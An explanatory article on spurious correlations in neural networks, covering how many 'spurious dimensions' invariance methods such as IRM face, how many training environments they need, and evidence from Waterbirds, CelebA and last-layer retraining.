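# How many dimensions do spurious correlations occupy in neural network representations, and how many training environments does that imply?

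## What are spurious features, environments and their dimensions?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a label and another property of the data that holds in the training set but may not hold elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a classifier can do well in training by responding to grass, then fail on a cow on a beach. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a real case in which networks for recognising pneumonia responded to hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

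One family of remedies, invariance learning, compares data from several sources and keeps only what predicts the label in the same way in all of them. The number of sources needed is usually given in terms of the number of "spurious dimensions", a phrase that can mean at least five different counts. On the same data, some of these counts can equal 1 while others equal 100.

### The Waterbirds dataset

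Much of the evidence comes from one small image dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. The background is the *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that is correlated with the label in training but may not be when the model is used. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

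A *group* is one combination of label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. Their sizes in the training set are:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Papers disagree about which of these group sizes belong to landbirds and which to waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the 3,498 images to waterbirds on water and the 56 to landbirds on water, and a table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) also lists waterbirds as the larger class. The dataset's creators do not list all four sizes, but they give a total of 4,795 images and identify the smallest group, with 56, as waterbirds on land. Only the assignment above fits this description, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses it too. The swap is probably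 only a mistake in describing the data. Hill and colleagues also note that some of the bird labels in Waterbirds are known to be wrong, so very small differences in accuracy on it mean little.

### What a network makes of the background

In a deep classifier, all the layers except the last turn an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, called the *representation* $\Phi(x)$. The *last layer* is linear. With two classes, it computes a score $w \cdot \Phi(x) + b$, whose sign decides the label.

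Researchers usually train both parts by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over the training examples. That average weights every image equally, so the 240 Waterbirds images with a mismatched background get 5% of the weight. A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly and get every image in the two mismatched groups wrong. Because average accuracy can be high despite this kind of failure, researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

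When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its errors appeared only on new images. A rule that used only the background would score zero on the worst group, so the network was using both the bird and the background.

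A *core feature* is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every source of data, such as the shape of the bird. A *spurious feature* is any quantity, in the input or inside the network, that carries information about a spurious attribute. A blue pixel in the corner is a spurious feature, and so is an entry of $\Phi(x)$ that increases when there is water in the picture. One attribute can therefore produce many spurious features, which makes counting difficult.

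### Environments and the aim of invariance learning

An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, and the link between spurious features and the label may differ between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, where 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. An environment is a mixture of groups in particular proportions, where each group contains only one combination of label and background. The standard Waterbirds dataset has four groups but only one training environment.

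ERM pools the environments and loses the information about how they differ. Invariance learning uses that difference. Its best-known method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), looks for a representation on which one and the same last layer is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

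where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. To see why this should remove the background, suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that camels stand in desert as often as cows stand on grass. A green picture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. A classifier that sees only the background has a different best prediction in each, so no single $w$ is optimal in both and the constraint rules that representation out. A representation of the animal's shape passes, provided shape predicts the animal equally well in both countries. The hope is that whatever passes will also work in environments that nobody has sampled, including ones where the background link reverses.

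The idea can work with as few as two environments. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted misleading words in texts so that the words agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, then reversed the link at test time. IRM beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine set-ups, which varied the dataset and how the shortcut arose, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. But this is an easy case for two environments, because each set-up had a single designated shortcut whose strength differed between them.

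In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that in a linear model of the data, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. The counterargument is that trained networks store spurious information in only a few linear directions, so the relevant dimension is small and few environments are enough.

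### Five things that "dimension" can mean

The reply answers the theorem only if both refer to the same number. A small example shows how much the candidate numbers can differ. Suppose the background is $a = +1$ for water and $a = -1$ for land, and it affects 100 pixels, each equal to $a$ plus its own independent noise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) generated the spurious half of their synthetic data in the same way in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, with one binary attribute shifting the mean of 100 features. For simplicity, let the raw pixels be the representation.

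| Quantity | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of spurious attributes | Properties of the input that go with the label in training but need not in use | 1 |
| Latent spurious dimension, $d_e$ | Spurious variables in the process assumed to generate the data | 100, if each pixel is a variable |
| Attribute rank | Linear directions to remove from the representation before no linear classifier can read the attribute | 1 |
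| Directions the classifier uses | Directions along which spurious features move the classifier's output | 0 or 1 |
| Shift rank, $r$ | Independent directions in which the link between spurious features and label can change across environments, including those met in use | Anything from 1 to 100 |

**Attributes.** The example has one spurious attribute by construction. In real data, the count depends on which properties someone has named. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examines six candidate attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label. ERM reached only 48.5% accuracy on blond men and 42.3% on blond people with beards. A method that corrected for gender alone raised accuracy on blond people with beards to 86.0%, because beards and gender overlap so heavily that they are hardly separate problems.

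The **latent spurious dimension** is the number of spurious variables in a model of the data. The model of Rosenfeld and colleagues draws a label $y = \pm 1$, then a vector of core variables $z_c$ with mean $y\mu_c$ and a vector of $d_e$ spurious variables $z_e$ with mean $y\mu_e$. The input is a function of the two vectors, $x = f(z_c, z_e)$. The vector $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, but $\mu_e$ can differ. (They call $z_e$ "environmental" rather than "spurious" because the label causes these variables in their model.) For complex data such as images, they expected $d_e$ to be much larger than the number of environments. In the pixel example, $d_e$ is 100 if each pixel is treated as a variable, but 1 if the background is the variable and the pixels are its noisy consequences, even though the images are the same.

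**Attribute rank.** On average, the two backgrounds differ by the same amount in every pixel, so their mean difference lies along the single direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Removing that direction subtracts the mean brightness of the 100 pixels from each pixel. This cancels the background value $a$ and leaves only noise, which has the same distribution for land and water. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can read the background from that noise, so the attribute rank is 1. Removing the background by deleting pixels would require deleting all 100, because each one carries $a$.

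A two-class linear layer has one weight vector $w$, so it responds to exactly one direction of the representation, however many directions carry information about the background. With $K$ classes, the limit is $K - 1$ directions, because only differences between the class scores matter. The architecture guarantees these limits, so a low number of directions is not evidence about the data. The direction also need not be $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, since the classifier might use only one pixel or put zero weight on all 100.

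**Shift rank.** Of the five, only the shift rank depends on data that may not have been collected yet. Suppose first that environments differ only in the fraction $p$ of birds whose background matches their label. The average value of each pixel, given the label, is then $(2p - 1)y$. Changing $p$ can make the link between pixels and label stronger, weaker or negative, but the averages only move along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so $r = 1$.

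Suppose the model is then used on photographs from a site where water brightens the first 50 pixels and darkens the other 50. The link at this site points in a new direction, perpendicular to the old one, so $r$ is at least 2. If every pixel's response to the background can vary independently, $r = 100$. The training data are identical in all these cases, and an attribute rank measured on them is always 1. Subtracting the mean brightness doesn't remove the background signal at the new site, because the brighter and darker halves cancel in the mean, so a classifier could detect the background there as easily as before.

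A low attribute rank measured on training data does not by itself imply a low shift rank. The shift rank might still be low in practice if real environments differ mostly in how often familiar backgrounds occur and seldom in what the backgrounds look like.

### Readable information and used information

The attribute rank concerns what can be extracted from a representation, while the classifier's directions concern what affects its output. Suppose swapping land for water moves the representation by a vector $\delta$. If $\delta$ is large compared with the noise, a new linear classifier trained on the representation can tell the backgrounds apart, and we call the background *readable*. The network's own score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. If $w$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, the score does not change, so the background is readable but not *used*.

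Researchers test whether an attribute is readable by freezing the network and training a new classifier, often called a probe, to predict the attribute from $\Phi(x)$. To test whether the network uses the attribute, they change it and observe the output. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a test similar to the second on Waterbirds by showing a trained network the bird alone and the background alone. The two scores added up to roughly the score for the complete image, so the background contributed to the decision independently of the bird.

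A feature can be almost perfectly readable from a network's representation and still go unused in its predictions. In another of their experiments, each image had an easy handwritten digit (0 or 1) in its top half and a harder digit (7 or 9) in its bottom half. The bottom digit was the core feature and determined the label, but the top digit also agreed with the label in every training image. The trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 0% when the halves disagreed. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the same network's representation, on data where the halves were unrelated, recovered the bottom digit with about 99% accuracy.

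*Last-layer retraining* takes advantage of this by keeping $\Phi$ fixed and fitting a new $w$. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced a version called *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which fits $w$ on data with equal numbers from each group and considerably improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Since $\Phi$ does not change, any background information that could be read from it before retraining can still be read afterwards. Grunenwald and colleagues likewise froze the encoder in their text experiments and trained only a linear layer on its 768 outputs, so IRM changed how much the classifier used the planted words but not how the encoder represented them.

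## Why do invariance methods need more environments than spurious dimensions?

Roughly, each training environment imposes one equation on a misleading direction, and a direction in $d_e$ dimensions has enough free numbers to satisfy $d_e$ of them. This argument assumes a particular data model and a particular method. Other methods get more equations from each environment, and in some problems extra environments don't help.

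### The model and the theorem

The theorem needs a few more details of the data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, and the core and spurious variables follow normal distributions centred on their class means:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Different values of the latent variables always give different inputs $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, and only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between environments. The learner knows which environment each example came from and has unlimited data from each of the $E$ training environments, so sampling error cannot cause a failure.

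The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, the best classifier that uses $z_c$ alone. IRM's constraint is that one last layer $w$ must be optimal in every training environment. For linear $f$ and linear $\Phi$, the theorem has two parts:

- If $E > d_e$ and the environments meet two non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that satisfies the constraint with a non-zero $w$ ignores the spurious variables. The resulting classifier is then safe in all possible environments.
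- If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious variables also satisfies the constraint, and its training loss is strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

Because of the second part, even a perfect optimizer would reach a solution that relies on spurious variables, since IRM minimizes loss among the solutions that satisfy its constraint.

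*Invariant Risk Minimization*, which introduced IRM, had already given a sufficient number of environments, but no lower bound. Its condition requires more than $d_e + d_e/d_c$ environments when the input has as many dimensions as there are latent variables and $\Phi$ recovers exactly the $d_c$ core variables. Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered the sufficient number and showed that IRM fails below it.

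### Counting the equations

Take a direction $p$ of length 1 in the space of spurious variables, and let the feature be $s = p \cdot z_e$. Given the label, $s$ is normal with mean $y\,(p \cdot \mu_e)$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log \frac{P(y=+1 \mid s)}{P(y=-1 \mid s)} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{2\, p \cdot \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

so the best last layer multiplies $s$ by $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. The feature passes as invariant if this coefficient is the same in every training environment, that is, if some constant $c$ satisfies

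$$p \cdot \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \qquad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

These are $E$ homogeneous linear equations in $d_e + 1$ unknowns (the entries of $p$, and $c$), so they have a non-zero solution whenever there are fewer equations than unknowns, that is, when $E \le d_e$. Rescaling that solution gives $p$ length 1. If the means are linearly independent, $c$ can also be non-zero, so $s$ predicts the label in training. With $d_e + 1$ environments in general position, the only solution is zero.

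When all the variances are equal, the condition holds exactly when the means all lie on one hyperplane, which is a line if $d_e = 2$ and a plane if $d_e = 3$. Two means always lie on a line, but a third usually isn't on that line.

IRM can use $s$ together with the core variables $z_c$. Because $s$ and $z_c$ are independent given the label, adding $s$ doesn't change the best coefficients on $z_c$. The combined classifier has lower training loss because it uses more information about the label than the core variables provide.

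### A case with two spurious dimensions

Let $d_e = 2$, let both training environments have unit variance, and let their means be $\mu_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mu_2 = (0, 1)$. The first spurious variable predicts the label only in the first environment and the second only in the second, so neither variable alone satisfies the invariance condition.

The sum $z_1 + z_2$ does pass. It corresponds to $p = (1, 1)$, left at length $\sqrt 2$ to keep the numbers round. Given $y$, this sum has mean $y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is $2 \cdot 1/2 = 1$ in both. A classifier using only the sign of the sum would be right about 76% of the time in either environment.

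ERM finds the same classifier. Swapping the two spurious variables leaves the distribution of the pooled data unchanged, so the ERM classifier gives them equal weight. Among classifiers that weight them equally, the one with coefficient 1 is optimal in each environment separately. The ERM solution therefore already satisfies the IRM constraint, and adding the constraint doesn't change it.

Adding a third environment with mean $\mu_3 = (-1, -1)$ rules out the sum. In this environment, the sum has mean $-2y$ and variance 2, so its best coefficient is $-2$ and the constraint fails. No other direction works either, because equal coefficients would require $p_1 = p_2 = -(p_1 + p_2)$, which forces both entries to zero. A classifier trained without the third environment could still rely on the sign of the sum, which would be right only about 8% of the time in that environment.

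A third environment with mean $(0.5, 0.5)$ would not have helped, because that point lies on the line through the first two means and the sum again has coefficient 1. Even many environments can therefore be insufficient if they differ in too few ways. Zhou and colleagues analysed this diversity of environments in 2026.

### An exception when the variances differ

The first non-degeneracy condition excludes cases like $(0.5, 0.5)$ by requiring that no mean be a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. The second requires at least two environments to differ in a ratio computed from the variances and from the weights that express one mean in terms of the others.

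Rosenfeld and colleagues treat violations of these conditions as having probability zero, but for the second condition this is wrong when $E$ is exactly $d_e + 1$. With that many means in general position, there is only one linear relation among them, and the ratio is the same for every environment. The theorem's conclusion can then fail if the variances differ. It still holds if the variances are equal, as in the example above, because the differences between the means span the whole spurious space.

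Suppose there is one core variable, with $\mu_c = 0.5$ and $\sigma_c^2 = 1$, and one spurious variable, with $(\mu_e, \sigma_e^2) = (1.5, 1)$ in the first environment and $(3.5, 3)$ in the second. The best coefficient on the spurious variable alone is 3 in the first environment and about 2.3 in the second, so the constraint rules it out. The mixture $z_c + z_e$ has mean 2 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 4 in the second, so its best coefficient is 2 in both and it satisfies the constraint. With equally common classes, the mixture predicts the training labels with 92% and 98% accuracy, compared with 69% for the core variable. IRM would therefore rely on the spurious variable even with two environments and only one spurious dimension.

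Mixing in a core variable adds a free constant to the right-hand side of every equation, and one more environment generally removes it. The safe number of environments for IRM is therefore $d_e + 2$ when variances differ. The extra environment hardly matters if $d_e$ is in the thousands, but it does matter to anyone who argues that two environments are enough because the relevant dimension is 1.

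### How much the false solution gains

A spurious solution can lower the training loss substantially. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with $E \le d_e$, a classifier that uses *only* spurious variables and satisfies the invariance constraint can make fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. When the classes are equally common, this happens in every environment where the spurious feature separates them by more standard deviations than the core variables do. In their simulations with unit spurious variance, the spurious classifier outperformed the invariant predictor until the number of environments reached roughly $d_e - d_c$, which would be about 90 for 100 spurious and 10 core variables.

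They also trained IRM on data from the model with three core and six spurious variables. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the core variables alone, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as well, as long as the spurious correlation held. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the correlation reversed at test time. With seven or more, IRM came close to the optimal invariant predictor. In some runs it came close with only six, possibly because the false solution is then a single point, which the optimizer can miss.

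These runs needed careful tuning. The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, called IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the last layer:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

For convex losses, the gradient is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$, so a large $\lambda$ approximately enforces the constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they chose $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

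### Adding spurious dimensions in the linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) ran a broader check in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. They designed three small linear problems, each with a "scrambled" version in which a fixed random rotation mixes core and spurious variables. They compared ERM and IRMv1 with two other invariance methods. IGA penalizes differences between the environments' gradients, and ANDMask updates a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in most environments. In one experiment, they added spurious dimensions while keeping 3 environments and 5 core dimensions.

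| Problem | What differs between environments | Effect of adding spurious dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1: regression on causes and effects of the target | One noise variance | None on IRMv1 or ANDMask; IGA fails from the first spurious dimension |
| Example 2: cows and camels on grass and sand | How often animal and background match, and how common cows are | All methods get worse until spurious dimensions equal core dimensions in number |
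| Example 3: core variables with a small margin | The whole vector of spurious means, drawn afresh each time | All methods get worse |

Example 3 is nearly the model of the theorem with equal variances, and it behaves as the theorem predicts. With five spurious dimensions and three environments, IRMv1 had an error rate of about 48%, while a classifier trained with the spurious link removed had almost none. When Aubin and colleagues instead increased the number of environments, IRMv1 and ANDMask approached the optimum at around six. (Scrambling made ANDMask collapse but did not affect IRMv1.)

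The other two problems fit $d_e$ less well. In Example 1 the matrices that link the target to the spurious variables are the same in every environment, so even a hundred spurious variables change together when one noise variance changes. This suggests replacing $d_e$ in the count with the shift rank. In Example 2 the grass and sand patterns are fixed, and the spurious link changes only through the matching probability, which is 95%, 97% or 99%. With five spurious dimensions, every method still had errors of 40% to 50%, although a count based on shift rank implies that three environments should be plenty.

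The likely cause is optimization and finite data. The core variables are scaled down by a factor of 100, so a classifier needs very large weights to use them. With more spurious dimensions, it also becomes easier to fit the whole training set using spurious variables alone. Once the training error is zero, the IRM penalty has little left to detect. So even with the correct number of environments, training in practice may not find a classifier that relies on the core variables.

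### Getting more equations from each environment

IRM compares environments only through their best last layers. The data contain other differences, and a method that uses them can need fewer environments.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, look for the spurious subspace directly. Their simplest method averages the positive examples within each environment. The core part of the average is the same in every environment, so any two averages differ only within the spurious subspace. $E$ environments give $E - 1$ independent differences, so spanning $d_e$ dimensions takes $d_e + 1$ environments. The method then projects those directions out and fits an ordinary classifier to what remains. It needs the same number of environments as the theorem, but no condition on the variances. The method also succeeds on the example above where IRM fails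 with two environments, because the difference between the two class averages there points exactly along the spurious variable.

With $k$ classes, each class supplies its own $E - 1$ differences, and the requirement becomes $k(E-1) \ge d_e$, or $\lceil d_e/k \rceil + 1$ environments. For 100 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, this gives 11 instead of 101. This works only if each class's differences add new directions. They don't in the two-class model above, because the class means are $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, so both classes give the same differences up to sign. If Wang and colleagues drop that symmetry, two classes need only $\lceil d_e/2 \rceil + 1$ environments.

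A version that uses covariances needs exactly two environments, however large $d_e$ is. Write the linear map as $x = Az_c + Bz_e$. Within one class, the covariance of $x$ is $\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$, and subtracting one environment's covariance from another's leaves

$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, BB^\top.$$

The core part cancels, and the whole spurious subspace can be read from the remaining matrix. This works only if the spurious variance differs between the two environments. In the two-dimensional example, where all variances are 1, the difference is the zero matrix and the method finds no spurious directions. If the variances are close, noise from a finite sample can hide the difference.

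When Wang and colleagues ran the linear unit tests with five spurious dimensions, both versions reached the best possible error on Example 3 once they had more than five environments. On a variant with unequal spurious variances, the covariance version needed only two environments. Both versions also solved Example 2 with few environments, so its training data contained enough information, and the other methods failed to use it.

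They then applied the methods to features from trained networks, treating each value of the spurious attribute (water or land, for example) as an environment. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for a network trained with ERM rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with class means and to 82.5% with covariances. On CelebA, it rose from 46.4% to 55.4% and 79.7%, respectively. The test images contain the same two backgrounds (or genders) as the training images, so these gains are only weak evidence that two environments would protect a classifier against a new kind of shift.

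Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, change the data model instead, letting the spurious covariance in each environment be an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, so environments differ in the shape of the noise as well as its size. Under this model, IRM can still fail whenever $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, and ERM can do worse than chance when the spurious means flip. Their method succeeds with high probability, and the number of environments it needs grows only as $\log d_e$.

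The algorithm works in rounds. Each round takes a small, new group of environments and finds the largest projection of the features under which the within-class covariances match across the group. The covariances of core features always match, so the projection keeps those features. The covariances of spurious features match only by coincidence, and a coincidence in one group is unlikely to recur in the next. Each round therefore removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, and roughly $\log_2 d_e$ rounds remove all $d_e$ of them.

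Chen and colleagues note that subtracting two covariance matrices solves their model with just two environments, so the logarithm is not a lower limit. But they call that algorithm extremely brittle and prefer an approach that carries over to neural networks. To test that approach, they added a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits. In training, the noise was linked to the digit, with a different covariance in each of 12 environments. At test time, it was unrelated to the digit. A three-layer network reached 56% accuracy with either ERM or IRM. Matching means and covariances at the last layer raised this to 65%, and matching them at every layer raised it to 78%, even though there were fewer environments than noise pixels.

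The methods that need fewer environments make stronger assumptions. IRM requires only that the relation between the core features and the label stay fixed, while the matching methods and the covariance method also require the core features to keep the same distribution within each class. In Example 1 of the unit tests, the variance of the core variables changes between environments, so a method that discarded every direction with a changing variance would discard the core variables too.

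### Representations that recognise the training environments

The linear theorem guarantees success with enough environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for arbitrary $f$ and $\Phi$ gives no number of environments that suffices.

They construct a misleading representation, here with unit variances. Around each training mean $\mu_e$ and its negative, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ in the spurious space, with $\epsilon$ a little above 1. If $z_e$ falls inside a ball, the representation outputs only the core variables. If it falls outside all of them, the representation outputs the spurious variables as well, and the last layer uses them as ERM would. Noise in $d_e$ dimensions has a typical length of $\sqrt{d_e}$, so nearly all training examples fall inside the balls. The fraction outside is at most

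$$\exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

which for $d_e = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$ is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so on any realistic training set the classifier looks invariant.

In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means (a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d_e}$), nearly every example falls outside the balls and the classifier behaves like ERM. If the training environments resemble each other and the spurious correlation reverses strongly enough in the new one, the classifier's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term. Preventing this would require training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments, and ERM should then do well too.

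The theorem proves that such a representation exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The construction also depends on training environments that barely overlap, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues pointed out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). The bound is weak when $d_e$ is small. For $d_e = 2$ and $\epsilon = 2$, it allows up to 78% of the training examples to fall outside the balls. A method that applies only linear maps to a frozen network's representation can't build these balls from that representation, so the linear count is more relevant for such methods.

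### When more environments do not help

Kamath and colleagues also found a failure that may persist however many training environments there are, in a problem with only two binary inputs. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core input $X_1$ equals $Y$, except that its sign flips with probability 0.1. The spurious input $X_2$ also equals $Y$, except that its sign flips with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. $\beta_e$ is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment, so the spurious correlation reverses at test time.

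If the last layer can be any function, IRM with squared loss solves this with two environments and predicts $0.8\,X_1$. The practical method restricts the last layer to linear functions, which here amounts to a single scale factor, so the constraint requires only that rescaling the output would not reduce the loss. One solution outputs $0.956\,X_1$ when the two inputs agree and $0.294\,X_1$ when they disagree. In the first environment the correct averages are 0.946 and 0.385, so the first output is slightly too high and the second is too low. These errors cancel in the constraint, and the same happens in the second environment.

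Adding more environments cannot remove this cancellation. For a fixed representation, the equation has the form $F + \beta_e G = 0$. If it holds for two values of $\beta_e$, then $F$ and $G$ are both zero and it holds for every value. The false solution also has a lower loss than the correct one whenever $\beta_e$ is below about 0.28, so linear IRM selects it even with infinitely many training environments in that range. In the test environment, the false solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the correct solution.

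All three classifiers still give the same yes-or-no answers here, since each output has the sign of $X_1$, so the failure affects their confidence and not their accuracy. The result also depends on the range of environments, since linear IRM picks the correct solution if the average $\beta_e$ in training is between 0.29 and 0.71. In a version of this setting with coloured digits and neural networks, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. It clearly beat ERM in the original coloured-digit problem, where the spurious input was the stronger signal.

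Unrestricted IRM has a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues built a family of environments in which two different inputs each have an invariant relation to the label. The predictor based on the first input has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The loss of the predictor based on the second input varies, rising towards 0.50 in some environments. If that loss is below 0.47 in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, which has the higher worst-case loss, even though the training environments were enough to identify every invariant relation correctly.

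Whether a finite number of environments is enough to identify the invariant relations depends on how the environments can vary. Kamath and colleagues considered families of environments described by a parameter $\theta$, with finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$ (smooth enough that their behaviour on any small interval determines them everywhere), almost any two environments are enough for unrestricted IRM to identify every relation that is invariant across the family. If the probabilities are only continuous, they can start to change in a new way outside the range seen in training. In one such family, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, even training on every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4 is not enough.

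## Do networks that rely on spurious features also learn the right ones?

Methods that work on a frozen network's representation can succeed only if that representation already contains the core features in a form a linear layer can use. A network with 60% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may not have learned what the birds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background too much weight.

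In most published tests, the second explanation is closer to the truth. The exceptions are mainly cases where the spurious correlation is nearly perfect or where the core features predict the label less reliably than the spurious ones. Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it looks, because pretraining on other images supplied most of the features.

### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

Last-layer retraining can separate the two explanations. If a new linear layer on the same frozen representation classifies the minority groups well, the core features were already there. Kirichenko and colleagues carry out DFR as follows:

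1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set, without using group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. Run held-out data through the remaining layers, store the representation of each example (2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50), and rescale each of these numbers to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all held-out examples from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from every other group.
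4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot \Phi(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the balanced subset, each label appears equally often with each background. The background alone therefore doesn't predict the label, and a classifier gains little by responding to it.

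The $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. This helps because the balanced Waterbirds subset has only about 500 images, far fewer than the 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging several fits also helps. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

### Birds without backgrounds

Some of the evidence comes from testing networks without retraining them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

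| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. It did badly on such images, but when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on images without backgrounds. The network in the last row was trained without backgrounds and got only 75.2% on ordinary images (first column), so a low score in that column doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut.

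The effect also appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the roles, making the background the label and the bird the spurious attribute. Networks trained on perfectly matched images scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone. So these networks use whatever goes with the label, rather than always relying on backgrounds.

### Results on four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues then showed with DFR that a new last layer can use these features when the background is still in the image. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with toxicity. The image networks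 had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the text network was BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO, a method from the researchers who created Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs group labels for the entire training set, while DFR needs them only for the held-out data. DFR matched Group DRO by changing only one layer, which was surprising because most earlier work had assumed that the whole network needed special training.

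But average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. These averages weight each group by its share of the training set, where the spurious attribute helps predict the label.

Fitting a new last layer to balanced data helped even when the first-stage training data contained no minority groups. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% with ERM to 89.0%. On CivilComments, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 66.5%.

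### Does specialised training produce better features?

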